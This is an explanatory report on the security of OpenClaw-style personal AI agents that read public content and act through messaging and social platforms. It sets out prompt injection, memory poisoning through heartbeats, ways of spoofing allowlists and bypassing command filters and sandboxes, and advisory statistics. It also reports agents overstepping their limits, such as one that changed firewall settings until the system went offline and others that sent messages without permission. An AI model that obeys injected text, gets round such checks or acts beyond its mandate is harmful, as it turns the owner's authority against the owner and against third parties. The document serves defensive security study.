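# Security and oversight risks of open-source AI agents connected to social platforms and the open internet

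## What these agents are and how they connect to public channels

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that turns its output into actions, such as running programs, changing files, browsing the web and sending messages. This software, called an agent framework, usually also gives the model a memory, a schedule and ways to communicate. The best-known open-source framework for personal use is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger started in November 2025. People install it on their own computer or a rented server, give it access to some of their accounts, and talk to it through an ordinary messaging app.

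An agent's owner is the person who sets it up, runs it, and can change or stop it. The security problem comes from OpenClaw combining three abilities in one program. An agent can open its owner's private files, read email, web pages and forum posts written by strangers, and publish text from the owner's accounts while the owner is asleep.

### One task, from message to action

OpenClaw's developers give a modest example of an agent's use in their post announcing version 2.0. A parent has the agent watch an inbox for emails from the children's school and send a Telegram message when something important arrives, such as homework or an activity that needs preparation.

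Suppose the parent asks for this in Telegram. Telegram is then the channel, the messaging or social service through which the agent receives and sends messages. WhatsApp, Signal, Discord or iMessage would also work. The request goes to the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the owner's machine and routes messages between the channels and the agent. OpenClaw's developers call the gateway "just the control plane" in the README, the code repository's introductory file, because the assistant is what people want.

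OpenClaw next assembles a prompt from the parent's message, the earlier conversation, a set of standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model usually runs on the servers of a model provider, the company or project that supplies it, though some owners run a model on their own hardware. The model returns text, which may include a request to use a tool. OpenClaw carries out the request, sends the result to the model, and repeats the cycle until the model produces a final answer. The whole process, from incoming message to final answer, is called a turn.

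In the school example, the tool request would create a scheduled job, which is a stored prompt with a time attached. The gateway then starts a turn whenever the job is due, without the parent typing anything. The model requests any new emails, receives their text, picks out what matters and sends a Telegram message if there is something to report.

The tools are more general than this task needs. In *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, Simon Willison (2026) published an OpenClaw installation's list of its own tools from February. It could read, write and edit files, run shell commands, search the web, fetch pages and control a browser. Shell access matters most because it lets the agent do nearly anything a person could do by typing at the same machine. According to *Agent runtime*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, the core tools are always available unless the owner sets a policy restricting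 them.

A tool gives the agent an ability, and a skill provides instructions for using that ability for a particular purpose. Each skill is an installable folder whose main file contains instructions in ordinary language, for instance on how to search a mailbox with a certain program. OpenClaw initially puts only each skill's name, description and file location into the prompt, and the model opens the whole file when a task calls for it. Owners can write skills themselves or download them from ClawHub, the project's public directory, but the model may then follow instructions written by a stranger.

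In a second example from the same announcement, the owner's brother asks by iMessage which iPad the owner bought for their father, and the owner tells the agent to find the answer and send it to the brother. The agent searches the owner's email for the receipt and replies in the owner's name. The reply contains information from a private mailbox, and the owner does not read it before it is sent. This is convenient here because the owner asked for it and the brother is the right recipient. The brother and the school are both non-owners, a term that covers anyone other than the owner who can reach the agent, either by writing to it or through content it reads.

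### The files behind every turn

A language model retains nothing between calls. An agent's continuity comes from text that the framework puts back into the model's context, which is everything the model receives as input. OpenClaw stores much of this text in plain files in a folder called the workspace. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, SOUL.md defines the agent's persona, tone and boundaries, USER.md describes the owner, TOOLS.md contains notes on tools, and MEMORY.md holds long-term memory.

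The May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *System prompt* says that these files enter the context on every turn, with a few exceptions. The August version of the *Agent runtime* page says they enter on the first turn of a new session. The two accounts may reflect different releases. The difference matters little for security. Either way, a sentence in MEMORY.md reaches the model in every later session without anyone requesting it, and only the delay before an edit takes effect would vary. By default, OpenClaw cuts any single file at 12,000 characters and the whole set at 60,000. Daily notes are kept in separate files, which the model normally searches only when needed.

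The agent can both read and edit these files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from an academic research group, stresses how easy editing is, since the files are plain text and changes need no compilation or deployment. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also lists the files as editable by both the agent and the user. The agent's ability to edit them makes persistent memory useful. If the parent mentions that the younger child has changed schools, the agent can write that down and take it into account when it checks the inbox next month. This ability also means that an agent's instructions in its third month may differ from those its owner wrote on the first day.

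The prompt includes a short safety reminder to avoid seeking power or bypassing oversight. OpenClaw's developers say such text is "advisory" and does not enforce anything. For enforcement, they point owners to four other mechanisms. A tool policy removes tools from the agent's reach, and an approval rule requires a person to confirm an action before the agent takes it. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs the agent can reach, and a channel allowlist restricts who can message the agent. All four work outside the model, so a persuasive message alone cannot disable them. The developers intentionally let the owner turn off any of them.

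### Heartbeats and scheduled jobs

Unlike an ordinary chatbot, OpenClaw can start work without anyone writing to it. It does this through scheduled jobs, like the school check, and through a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to look for anything that needs attention. Willison considers scheduling one of the two big attractions of this kind of software, along with controlling one's computer from a phone.

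The way the heartbeat works changed during 2026. In the May version of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the agent used a checklist in a workspace file, HEARTBEAT.md. The later version records that by October the gateway ran the heartbeat as a separate job and the developers had narrowed the default prompt. That prompt told the model not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats, and to stay silent if nothing needed attention. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes the newest arrangement, in which setup creates an ordinary job named "Proactive check" that still runs every 30 minutes, and OpenClaw no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md. Owners can edit or delete the job like any other, and a deleted job does not return when the gateway restarts.

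These changes improve visibility, since an owner can now find the wake-up in a list and see what prompt it carries. But at a heartbeat or a scheduled job, an agent with a shell and a social media account can still take an unsupervised action, one that no person specifically requested or reviewed before it took effect. A check that finds nothing and ends silently is harmless, but a public post written at three in the morning may not be, even if the owner once gave a general instruction to "be active" on the platform.

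### From a WhatsApp relay to a foundation

OpenClaw began as a command-line tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. Willison traced its names through the code's revision history, starting with Warelay on 24 November 2025. In December it became Clawdis, described at first as a "WhatsApp Gateway for AI Agents" and by the 19th as a "Personal AI Assistant". In January it was called Clawdbot. After Anthropic, which makes the Claude model, complained about the trademark, Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later. Articles from those weeks use Clawdbot, Moltbot and OpenClaw for the same software.

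Willison counted over 114,000 stars for OpenClaw on the code-hosting site GitHub about two months after its first version, and 196,000 by 15 February. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports about 388,000 stars on 26 August and 81,000 forks, which are copies of the code that others can develop separately. A star is only a bookmark, so star counts are weak evidence of how many agents are running. The closest figure to a measure of usage is from OpenClaw's own foundation, which claimed in July that 4.5 million new "claws", or agents, were being created every week, but did not explain how it counted them. One person can create many agents and abandon most of them within the hour, so the number is better evidence of heavy experimentation than of millions of agents in steady use.

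The organisation behind the code took longer to form. In mid-February, Steinberger announced that he was moving to OpenAI and planned to hand the project to an independent foundation. Osawa and Drew reported in *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* that, in the meantime, volunteers were trying to keep up with the technical and logistical demands. In July, the OpenClaw Foundation described itself as an American non-profit with ten full-time staff, six of them engineers. OpenAI is among its major donors, and Steinberger, now an OpenAI employee, still makes the technical decisions. OpenAI has committed to keeping the project open and independent, but it is only one of the model providers the software is meant to work with. Outsiders can judge that commitment only by how the project is run.

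Version 2.0, officially numbered 2026.8.1, followed on 30 August 2026. OpenClaw's developers count 933 contributors to it, 569 of them new, and more than 16,000 accepted code changes, about half of the project's total. The project had already published 106 releases in the 230 days before that. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists changes including installation, memory, skills, automations and security. Much of the work made setup easier, which brings in owners with less technical knowledge, but the sandbox remained off by default. Releases have continued, including OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), which added full backups. Findings about OpenClaw therefore need a date, because a test from February, for example, covers software that has since changed a great deal.

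### What an open licence changes

OpenClaw is released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, alter and redistribute the software. Developers in China, for instance, have adapted it to work with DeepSeek models and domestic messaging apps. Owners can also delete safety instructions or remove approval steps, and publish the altered version for others.

A company that sells a closed product has more control. When Anthropic introduced remote control for its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2026, Willison had to approve every new action, and an option for skipping approvals seemed to have no effect. Anthropic could impose that requirement on all its customers at once. The OpenClaw Foundation can change the defaults in its next release, but it cannot make anyone install it or shut down copies already running.

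Owners can also choose which model their agent uses. If a provider refuses a request or closes an account, the owner can switch to another provider's model or run one at home, where no provider sees the traffic. Models differ in how easily hostile text misleads them, so two agents with otherwise identical settings can behave quite differently under the same attack. An early 2026 version of the README recommended Anthropic's Opus 4.6 partly for its resistance to such text, though it allowed any model.

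Openness also helps defenders, because anyone can inspect the code. Much of what is known about OpenClaw's weaknesses comes from outsiders who did.

It also makes imitation easy, and "claw" has become a general word for agents that run on personal hardware, communicate through messaging services and can schedule their own tasks. The alternatives differ most in how they isolate the agent. NanoClaw has a small core, which Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher whom Willison quotes, put at about 4,000 lines of code, few enough to understand as a whole. Karpathy also noted that NanoClaw runs everything in containers by default. A container is a type of sandbox in which a program can access only the files and connections that someone has granted it. OpenClaw offers comparable isolation as an optional setting. NemoClaw, from the chip maker NVIDIA, installs OpenClaw together with NVIDIA's own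 open models and a protective layer called OpenShell.

Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, starts each scheduled job in a fresh session, whereas a heartbeat continues the existing conversation with its full context, according to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*. A fresh session keeps text from an earlier chat out of the job's context. Unlike a container, it does not by itself limit which files or networks the job can reach. Neither kind of isolation controls what an agent writes on a social platform once it holds the key to an account there.

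### How an agent joins a social platform

An agent can use most platforms through a browser, as a person does, or with an API key, a secret string that identifies an account to the site's servers. Moltbook, an internet forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026, is unusual because he built it for agents. Agents post, comment and vote in topic groups, and humans are only supposed to watch, but at first the site had no way to check whether a user was an agent or a human.

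Joining takes little effort from the owner. The owner points the agent to Moltbook's skill, which contains plain-language instructions for registering, obtaining an API key, and sending posts and comments by shell command. The owner then confirms the link to the agent by posting a message on X. The skill also includes an instruction to add Moltbook to the agent's heartbeat routine, so that the agent fetches an instruction file from the site and follows it. Schlicht has said that agents check the site about every half hour, which matches OpenClaw's default interval.

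This design lets agents pick up new features and corrections from Moltbook without any work by their owners. But the instruction file sits on Moltbook's server, so whoever runs the site, or an intruder who gained control of the server, can rewrite it at any time. Agents that still fetch the file will receive the new text at their next visit, with no update notice for the owner to accept or decline. Owners who read the skill carefully when they install it can see the instruction to obey the file, but they can't check what the file will contain later.

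Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum, which gave it the ability to change the instructions visiting agents receive. By 6 June, Moltbook claimed about 2.9 million registered agents, of which about 207,000 had a verified human owner. Many of the registered accounts may be idle.

OpenClaw has retired HEARTBEAT.md, but an instruction in that file to visit Moltbook could survive the upgrade because the migration tool imports supported content into the new scheduled job. The change does not affect agents on older versions.

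### Whose instructions the model follows

The foundation's stated aim is an agent that "answers to you and you alone". This is hard to achieve because a model receives the owner's request, the workspace files and a stranger's email as text in one context. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its owner did not give. It is direct when the attacker writes to the agent, for example in a Discord group where the agent answers questions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a post on Moltbook.

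A channel allowlist can stop strangers from messaging the parent's agent on Telegram, which blocks most direct attempts. It doesn't stop attempts sent to the school inbox, because the agent has to read incoming mail to do its job, and anyone who knows the address can send some.

Moltbook's instruction file falls somewhere between an owner's instruction and a prompt injection. The owner agreed, at least in general terms, that the agent should follow the file, so the agent is doing what its owner wanted as long as the file only explains how to read and post. If the site's operator added a request that the owner would never have accepted, the new text would be an indirect prompt injection, delivered by a route the owner had set up.

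## Why reading public content is dangerous for an agent that can act

Prompt injection matters because of what an agent can do after reading the text. If an ordinary chatbot follows a stranger's instruction, its user gets a strange answer. If an OpenClaw agent follows one, it may open files, run programs or send messages with the owner's credentials. The argument that this is dangerous has four premises:

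1. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.
2. The agent reads text written by strangers.
3. The agent can reach private data or powerful tools.
4. The agent can send data out or change things.

If all four conditions hold, a stranger can sometimes use the owner's authority without the owner's password. In the school example, the agent that opens a stranger's email can also send messages and may be able to read the family's other mail. Whether a hostile email works then depends on how well the model distinguishes the parent's request from the stranger's text.

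### One stream of text

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which defends the first premise. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a much older problem. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website pastes whatever a visitor types into a form straight into a database command, so a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can make the database run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which give the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so that it never treats the text as a command.

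Language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow it. Developers can train a model to favour its instructions, label the outside text as data, or scan it for suspicious content. These measures lower the odds of a successful attack, but they add a distinction between instructions and data that the model's design lacks. David C therefore sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

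A model with no built-in boundary between commands and untrusted text could still learn to respect one very consistently. People hear orders and gossip through the same ears and mostly keep them apart. But a parameterised query prevents SQL injection every time, by construction, whereas a model resists prompt injection with some probability that nobody can calculate in advance. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, January 2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan say they don't know whether an immune model is possible while commands and untrusted text share one channel.

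### The confused deputy

David C thinks a better comparison is the "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into using permissions they don't have themselves. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare let the compiler write to a system folder so that it could store usage statistics there, but the folder also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing information.

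The compiler had permission to use that file, but the customer did not. Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler got its authority from both the customer and the company and could not indicate which it was using for a given write. Tymshare first added a way to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred "capabilities", which are tokens that each identify a file and grant the right to use it. A customer who wants output in a certain file has to hand over the token for it, which is possible only if they already have that token.

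An agent is a deputy in much the same way. It works for its owner, but strangers write some of the text that determines its next step. When it sends an email, the mail service receives a valid login and cannot detect whether the instruction came from the owner or from a newsletter. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly advises companies that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised, so security teams must also verify on whose behalf an agent acts.

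The Tymshare compiler's code had one place that wrote statistics and another that wrote debugging output, so programmers could attach the right authority to each. A language model, by contrast, produces its next action from all its context at once, and no line of code records whose request the action serves. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Hardy's remedy can still work outside the model, though. The school job could hold only two tokens, one for reading a single mail folder and another for messaging a single Telegram chat.

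David C also recommends a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. By this rule, an agent reading a public forum should have no more power over its owner's computer than an anonymous forum user.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 16 June 2025) is the best-known short version of the argument. The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into finding private data and sending it out. The agent can send data without writing a message, for example by loading an image from a web address that contains the data. A single tool can also combine all three. Willison's example is a GitHub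 connector that could read public issue reports written by anyone, access private code and publish proposed changes. Vendors usually fixed such leaks promptly in their own products, but they can't do this for people who combine tools themselves, as most OpenClaw users do.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (31 October 2025) turned the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things: [A] process untrustworthy inputs, [B] access sensitive systems or private data, and [C] change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must not run autonomously, and a person or another reliable check must approve its actions. Meta credits Willison and a similarly named rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser.

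The main difference is in the third item. Willison's covers only sending data out, so the trifecta describes data theft. Meta's also covers changing things, including deleting files, making unwanted purchases and posting in the owner's name. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed this because some of the nastiest attacks steal nothing. But he soon objected, as quoted in a discussion of *New prompt injection papers* (2025), that Meta's diagram had marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as "safe", although this pair can do harm even when the agent has no access to private data.

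This objection is central for agents on social platforms, since their purpose is to read strangers' posts and publish replies. An agent with an empty computer and its own forum account satisfies the Rule of Two, but a stranger might still get it to publish abuse, spam, or text that misleads the next agent to read it. Meta itself lists spam, agent mistakes and misinformation in answers among the problems the rule does not prevent.

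Meta illustrates the rule with three ways to limit an email assistant to two of the properties: it could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real data, or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The rule concerns what an agent *can* do in a session, even if its task doesn't require it. The parent's school job only needs to message the parent, so it would fit the third case if its tools were limited to that. But OpenClaw's core tools stay available unless the owner restricts them, and with a shell and an internet connection, the job can send data almost anywhere.

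### When the text takes effect later

Neither list mentions memory. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) proposes persistent memory as a fourth element. Without it, hostile text has to be in the model's context when the agent acts, but an agent with persistent memory may copy a sentence into a file and read it again weeks later, or collect several fragments that look harmless separately and form an instruction only when combined. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and was reasoning from OpenClaw's design, so its article alone would be weak evidence, but later experiments support the basic mechanism. *ZoneClaw* (2026) reports that content stored in one session affected unrelated later tasks, including scheduled ones, and *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports that harmful stored rules did not generally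 fade after rounds of harmless use.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways a stranger's text can get into an agent's memory. The simplest is text that tells the agent to remember something. The agent's standing instructions may also ask it to save whatever seems relevant, in which case a false statement can get in without containing any instruction. When a conversation grows too long, the framework has the model summarise it, and the summary may keep the stranger's claims alongside the owner's. Finally, some agents turn a completed task into a new skill, including any bad step a stranger introduced. An attacker needs to succeed only once. Dash and colleagues found no robust tracking of where stored entries came from, so the model later treats them as trusted knowledge.

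*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) traces the weakness to the agent's ability to rewrite its own persistent files. In *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), for example, Deng, Zhang and colleagues planted a false policy rule in an agent's memory, and the agent refused harmless requests in later sessions.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, argue that an attacker doesn't even need to inject an instruction. In their example, an agent checking email in the background reads a message, apparently from a colleague, that recommends a particular version of some software. The owner never opens the message. Days later, the owner asks the agent to install the software, and the agent chooses that version. A web search would probably have given the owner a link to check, but this recommendation comes without its source and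 looks like the agent's own knowledge.

The experiments used OpenClaw's release of 24 January 2026, in which heartbeats shared a session with the owner's chat and the chat window hid the intermediate steps. The developers have since changed the heartbeat, but the same risk remains for any job that reads strangers' text and can write to memory.

Memory also makes the Rule of Two harder to apply. Meta counts properties per session and treats a new session as a fresh start. Suppose an agent browses the web in the morning, with no access to anything private, and writes a note to MEMORY.md. In the afternoon it opens the owner's bank statements and sends an email, without reading anything from outside. Counted separately, each session has only two of the properties, but the note may carry text from the morning's web page into the afternoon's context. For the rule to work, an owner would have to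 count a memory file as untrusted input whenever a session that reads strangers' text can write to it.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is now the most outdated. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that early models often followed a plain instruction planted on a web page, and that newer ones are less vulnerable. The best result so far is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models working with an automatic check on their actions.

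This result makes claims that models fall for almost anything out of date, but reading public content is still dangerous for an agent that can act. Even if the 720 attempts had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. They were repeats of 72 scenarios, which makes the result weaker evidence about new kinds of attack. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, and a determined attacker would adapt them to the current one. The test used a coding agent with a particular safeguard, while OpenClaw owners can run any model, including much weaker ones. Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

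Less than three weeks later, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on the same product that worked 80% of the time, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Willison accepted a reader's correction that the attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions from the website. The attack is therefore better evidence against relying on the model and its automatic check than against the 720-attempt result.

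Small failure rates matter more here than in most engineering because attackers can try again. If a filter stops 95% of attempts, an attacker who makes twenty independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a similar chance takes about a thousand attempts, but a single post on a busy agent forum might reach that many agents. Real attempts are not independent, because agents running the same model will tend to resist or fall for the same text.

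OpenAI compares an agent that can be tricked to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie successfully, so it caps the refunds instead of demanding perfect judgment. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, whereas prompt injection exploits the way the model is built. Schneier and Raghavan add that people draw on social experience and workplace procedures, and tend to stop when something feels wrong. They concede that these defenses often fail, as when a caller posing as a police officer persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search employees.

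Results from the following August cast some doubt on their claim that models are far more gullible than people, but the human comparison doesn't weaken the argument much. If a careful assistant can be fooled, that is a reason to limit what it can do alone. A post that fools one agent might also fool thousands of others that share its model the same night, whereas a lie that fools one refund clerk does not automatically fool thousands of other clerks.

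Permissions are the most effective reply, because they can make the third or fourth premise false. In June 2026 Willison praised OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which restricts outgoing network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. Fixed rules enforce the restriction, so hostile text can't lift it by manipulating a model. Such text can still make ChatGPT's answer wrong, but getting the data out is much harder. The rules need to be written carefully, because Willison has also collected cases in which researchers got data out through a destination that the vendor had approved.

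Restricting an OpenClaw agent's permissions makes it less useful to its owner. A sandboxed agent with its own forum account and no private files avoids most of the danger, but it can't find the receipt for the father's iPad. The owner could instead let the agent keep the mailbox and give up the forum. The argument therefore shows only that a stranger's text has a route to the owner's authority when all four premises hold. Removing any of the last three closes that route.

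We can't tell from this argument how often anyone takes that route. That depends on how many people try, which model and settings they face, and whether they can place text where the agent will read it. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists this last condition among the preconditions for indirect injection. Willison, who has warned about the problem for years, told *The Economist* in September 2025 that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way.

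### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also do damage when none of the text it reads is malicious. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls this "harmful misoperation" and distinguishes it from prompt injection. The owner gives a vague instruction, and the agent, seeing only part of the situation, takes an irreversible step the owner never intended. The paper classifies risks but does not measure them. Deng and colleagues describe a case in which an agent given a basic diagnostic request changed firewall settings and stopped services, with a plausible local reason for each step, until nobody could reach the system.

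An unsupervised action therefore differs from a hijacked action, in which the agent uses its owner's authority to carry out someone else's instruction. Many actions are both, but an owner can supervise a hijacked action and still approve it because the request is cleverly disguised. An agent can also publish a tactless comment unsupervised at a heartbeat without being hijacked, which even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not prevent.

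Human review tends to come too late. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes does so 48 times a day, including 16 times while its owner sleeps for eight hours. Each time, it can finish several tool calls before a person has read the first. An owner could require approval for every action, but would then have to respond during the night or let the work wait. Meta acknowledges that its rule is hard to apply to background processes, where human approval can be disruptive or ineffective.

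Frequent approval requests also wear people out. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts. In a study it commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic alternative, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Real owners may be more careful with their own files. But Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see and only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that people review better when the agent asks rarely and shows them the whole task.

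Not every unsupervised action is a problem. If an agent sorts photographs into the wrong folders overnight, the owner can move them back in the morning. But if it posts something publicly, other people and other agents may have copied the post before the owner wakes up. If the parent's agent posts the name of the younger child's new school on a forum, the information is public whether a stranger coaxed it from the agent or the model included it in a friendly introduction.

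## Flaws found in the code, the installations and the add-ons

Limiting an agent's permissions protects its owner only if the software enforces the limits correctly. A channel allowlist has to identify who sent a message, and a command filter has to determine what a command will do before the agent runs it. In early 2026, researchers found that OpenClaw often failed at both.

### What 470 advisories describe

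An advisory is a notice describing a security flaw in software. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, by Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) of Texas A&M University, covers the 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. It groups them by the part of the system where the flaw lay.

| Part of the system | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
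| Gateway | Routes messages and controls access to the other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel adapters | Connect the gateway to Telegram, Slack and similar services | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command filter | Decides which shell commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Passes the model's requests to its tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | Isolates the agent from the rest of the machine | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Add abilities and instructions | 28 | 6.0% |
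| Model's context | Holds everything the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| All other parts | Host system, link to the model provider, messages between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. Every other part communicates through it, so an intruder who controls it can reach all of them.

The pace of discovery increased quickly. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 advisories, up to 16 February. Another 150 followed in the rest of that month, and 247 more by mid-April. OpenClaw's code was growing at the time, but much of the rise was probably because more people were looking for flaws. One of them was Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE, who reports in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that the company's autonomous AI system found 15 flaws in a couple of weeks.

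OpenClaw rejected more reports than it accepted. In the project's post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, Steinberger counts 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, of which the project published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. It closed 95 of the 109 reports marked critical. Some of the invalid reports treated the program's intended ability to run commands as a flaw. Steinberger blames the many poor submissions and the prestige of finding a flaw in a famous project. That's plausible, but the maintainers were judging reports about their own software by their own definition of a flaw. The 535 published reports therefore cover only what the project accepts as flaws, and the total of 1,309 includes reports that may not describe flaws.

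### Names that anyone could take

The parent in the school example might allow only two people to message the agent on Telegram. Telegram gives every account a permanent number, and users can also choose a username, which they can later give up. OpenClaw accepted either as proof of the sender's identity. If a trusted relative gave up a username on the allowlist, the next person to claim it could give the agent instructions.

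Impersonation was even easier on Nextcloud Talk, a chat service that organisations can host themselves. Any user could get past an owner's OpenClaw allowlist by changing their display name to match a name on it, without a password or special privileges.

Suwansathit and colleagues examined an earlier set of 35 channel advisories and found this error in 13 of them, affecting Discord, Google Chat, Matrix and iMessage among others. In ten more, adapters failed to verify that an incoming request came from the platform. In the remaining 12, adapters leaked credentials or let hostile content through to the agent.

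OpenClaw's developers had intended the username rule as a feature, and one of the project's automated tests confirmed that a person listed by username could get through. Their fix kept the test but reversed the expected result. They also had to write a repair tool that looks up the permanent number behind each listed username, because the fix would otherwise have locked out people whom owners had legitimately allowed.

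Suwansathit and colleagues say the flaws recur because different developers wrote the adapters for different platforms, and each decided separately how to identify a sender. They argue that a single shared function would have prevented all 13 flaws. A mistake in that function might have affected every platform, but the developers could have corrected it with one change.

### Filters and sandboxes

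The command filter had a similar weakness because it checked commands by their written form. The shell that runs a command parses the text by its own rules and may join pieces that the filter treated as separate. Some programs can also start other programs, and some accept shortened forms of their options, so a filter that blocked the full name of a dangerous option could miss the abbreviation.

The developers fixed three such gaps between 22 and 24 February. Suwansathit and colleagues think that forbidding more phrases will not solve the general problem, because the filter needs to interpret a command as the shell would. This is difficult because the same command can be written in many ways. A safer fallback is to refuse anything the filter can't interpret, and the developers did this for at least one of the three gaps.

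The sandbox flaws arose because OpenClaw passed the owner's configuration to Docker, a common program for running containers, without checking it. Anyone who could alter that configuration, for instance through a malicious plugin, could give the container access to the machine it was supposed to protect. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six, which suggests there had been little checking before. The flaws didn't affect owners who had left the sandbox off, but those owners had no isolation in the first place.

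### Why only eleven concern the model's context

Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern prompt injection, but this count can understate the problem because advisories record faults in code, and a successful injection may not involve any. For example, a stranger's email might cause the parent's agent to forward a private message. The gateway delivers the email, the model outputs a request to send a message, and the gateway sends it. Every part of OpenClaw has worked as its developers intended, so there is no faulty code to repair or report in an advisory.

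The 11 advisories cover code that made manipulation easier than necessary. For example, OpenClaw copied descriptions of Slack channels into the system prompt, where the model would read them alongside its standing instructions. It also stored messages from one agent session to another as if a user had typed them. The developers fixed the second fault by recording where each message came from and labelling those from other sessions. The label is useful, but it still depends on the model taking it into account.

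OpenClaw's security policy keeps the number of advisories low by excluding prompt injection attacks unless they also bypass a policy, an authentication check or the sandbox. It lists injection-only reports among common false positives, which the maintainers typically close without changing any code. This is a defensible way to sort bug reports, because the maintainers cannot patch a model that another company supplies. But it also means that successful injections could become much more common without adding to the number of advisories.

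According to the project's documentation from January 2026, "prompt injection is not solved", and the website of its security programme lists direct and indirect injection among the documented attacks on agents. The website also has the line "Nothing is out of scope", which seems to contradict the policy. The two are compatible if the programme covers every risk the project studies and the policy covers only what the project will treat as a bug. Someone who had read only the website could easily be surprised when the maintainers closed their report.

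### What users and developers reported

Users and developers also discuss problems that never become advisories. For *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and 358 issues labelled as security-related in OpenClaw's GitHub repository. The researchers, at York University in Canada, used two language models to pick out 1,218 possibly relevant posts, then checked them by hand. They kept 162 posts and 180 issues.

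They labelled each report using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. A report could receive several labels, and there were 521 in total, of 59 types. The most common were access control failures, with 184 labels (35.3%), followed by exposure of sensitive information with 96 and injection with 87. In one of the access control cases, a user had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and complained that it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another user's agent got stuck repeating a failed task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours.

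Injection makes up 16.7% of the York labels, while the model's context accounts for only 2.3% of the Texas advisories. The categories differ, since the York group also counted ordinary failures to check input, but the contrast is still a reason not to treat either percentage as the true share of the danger.

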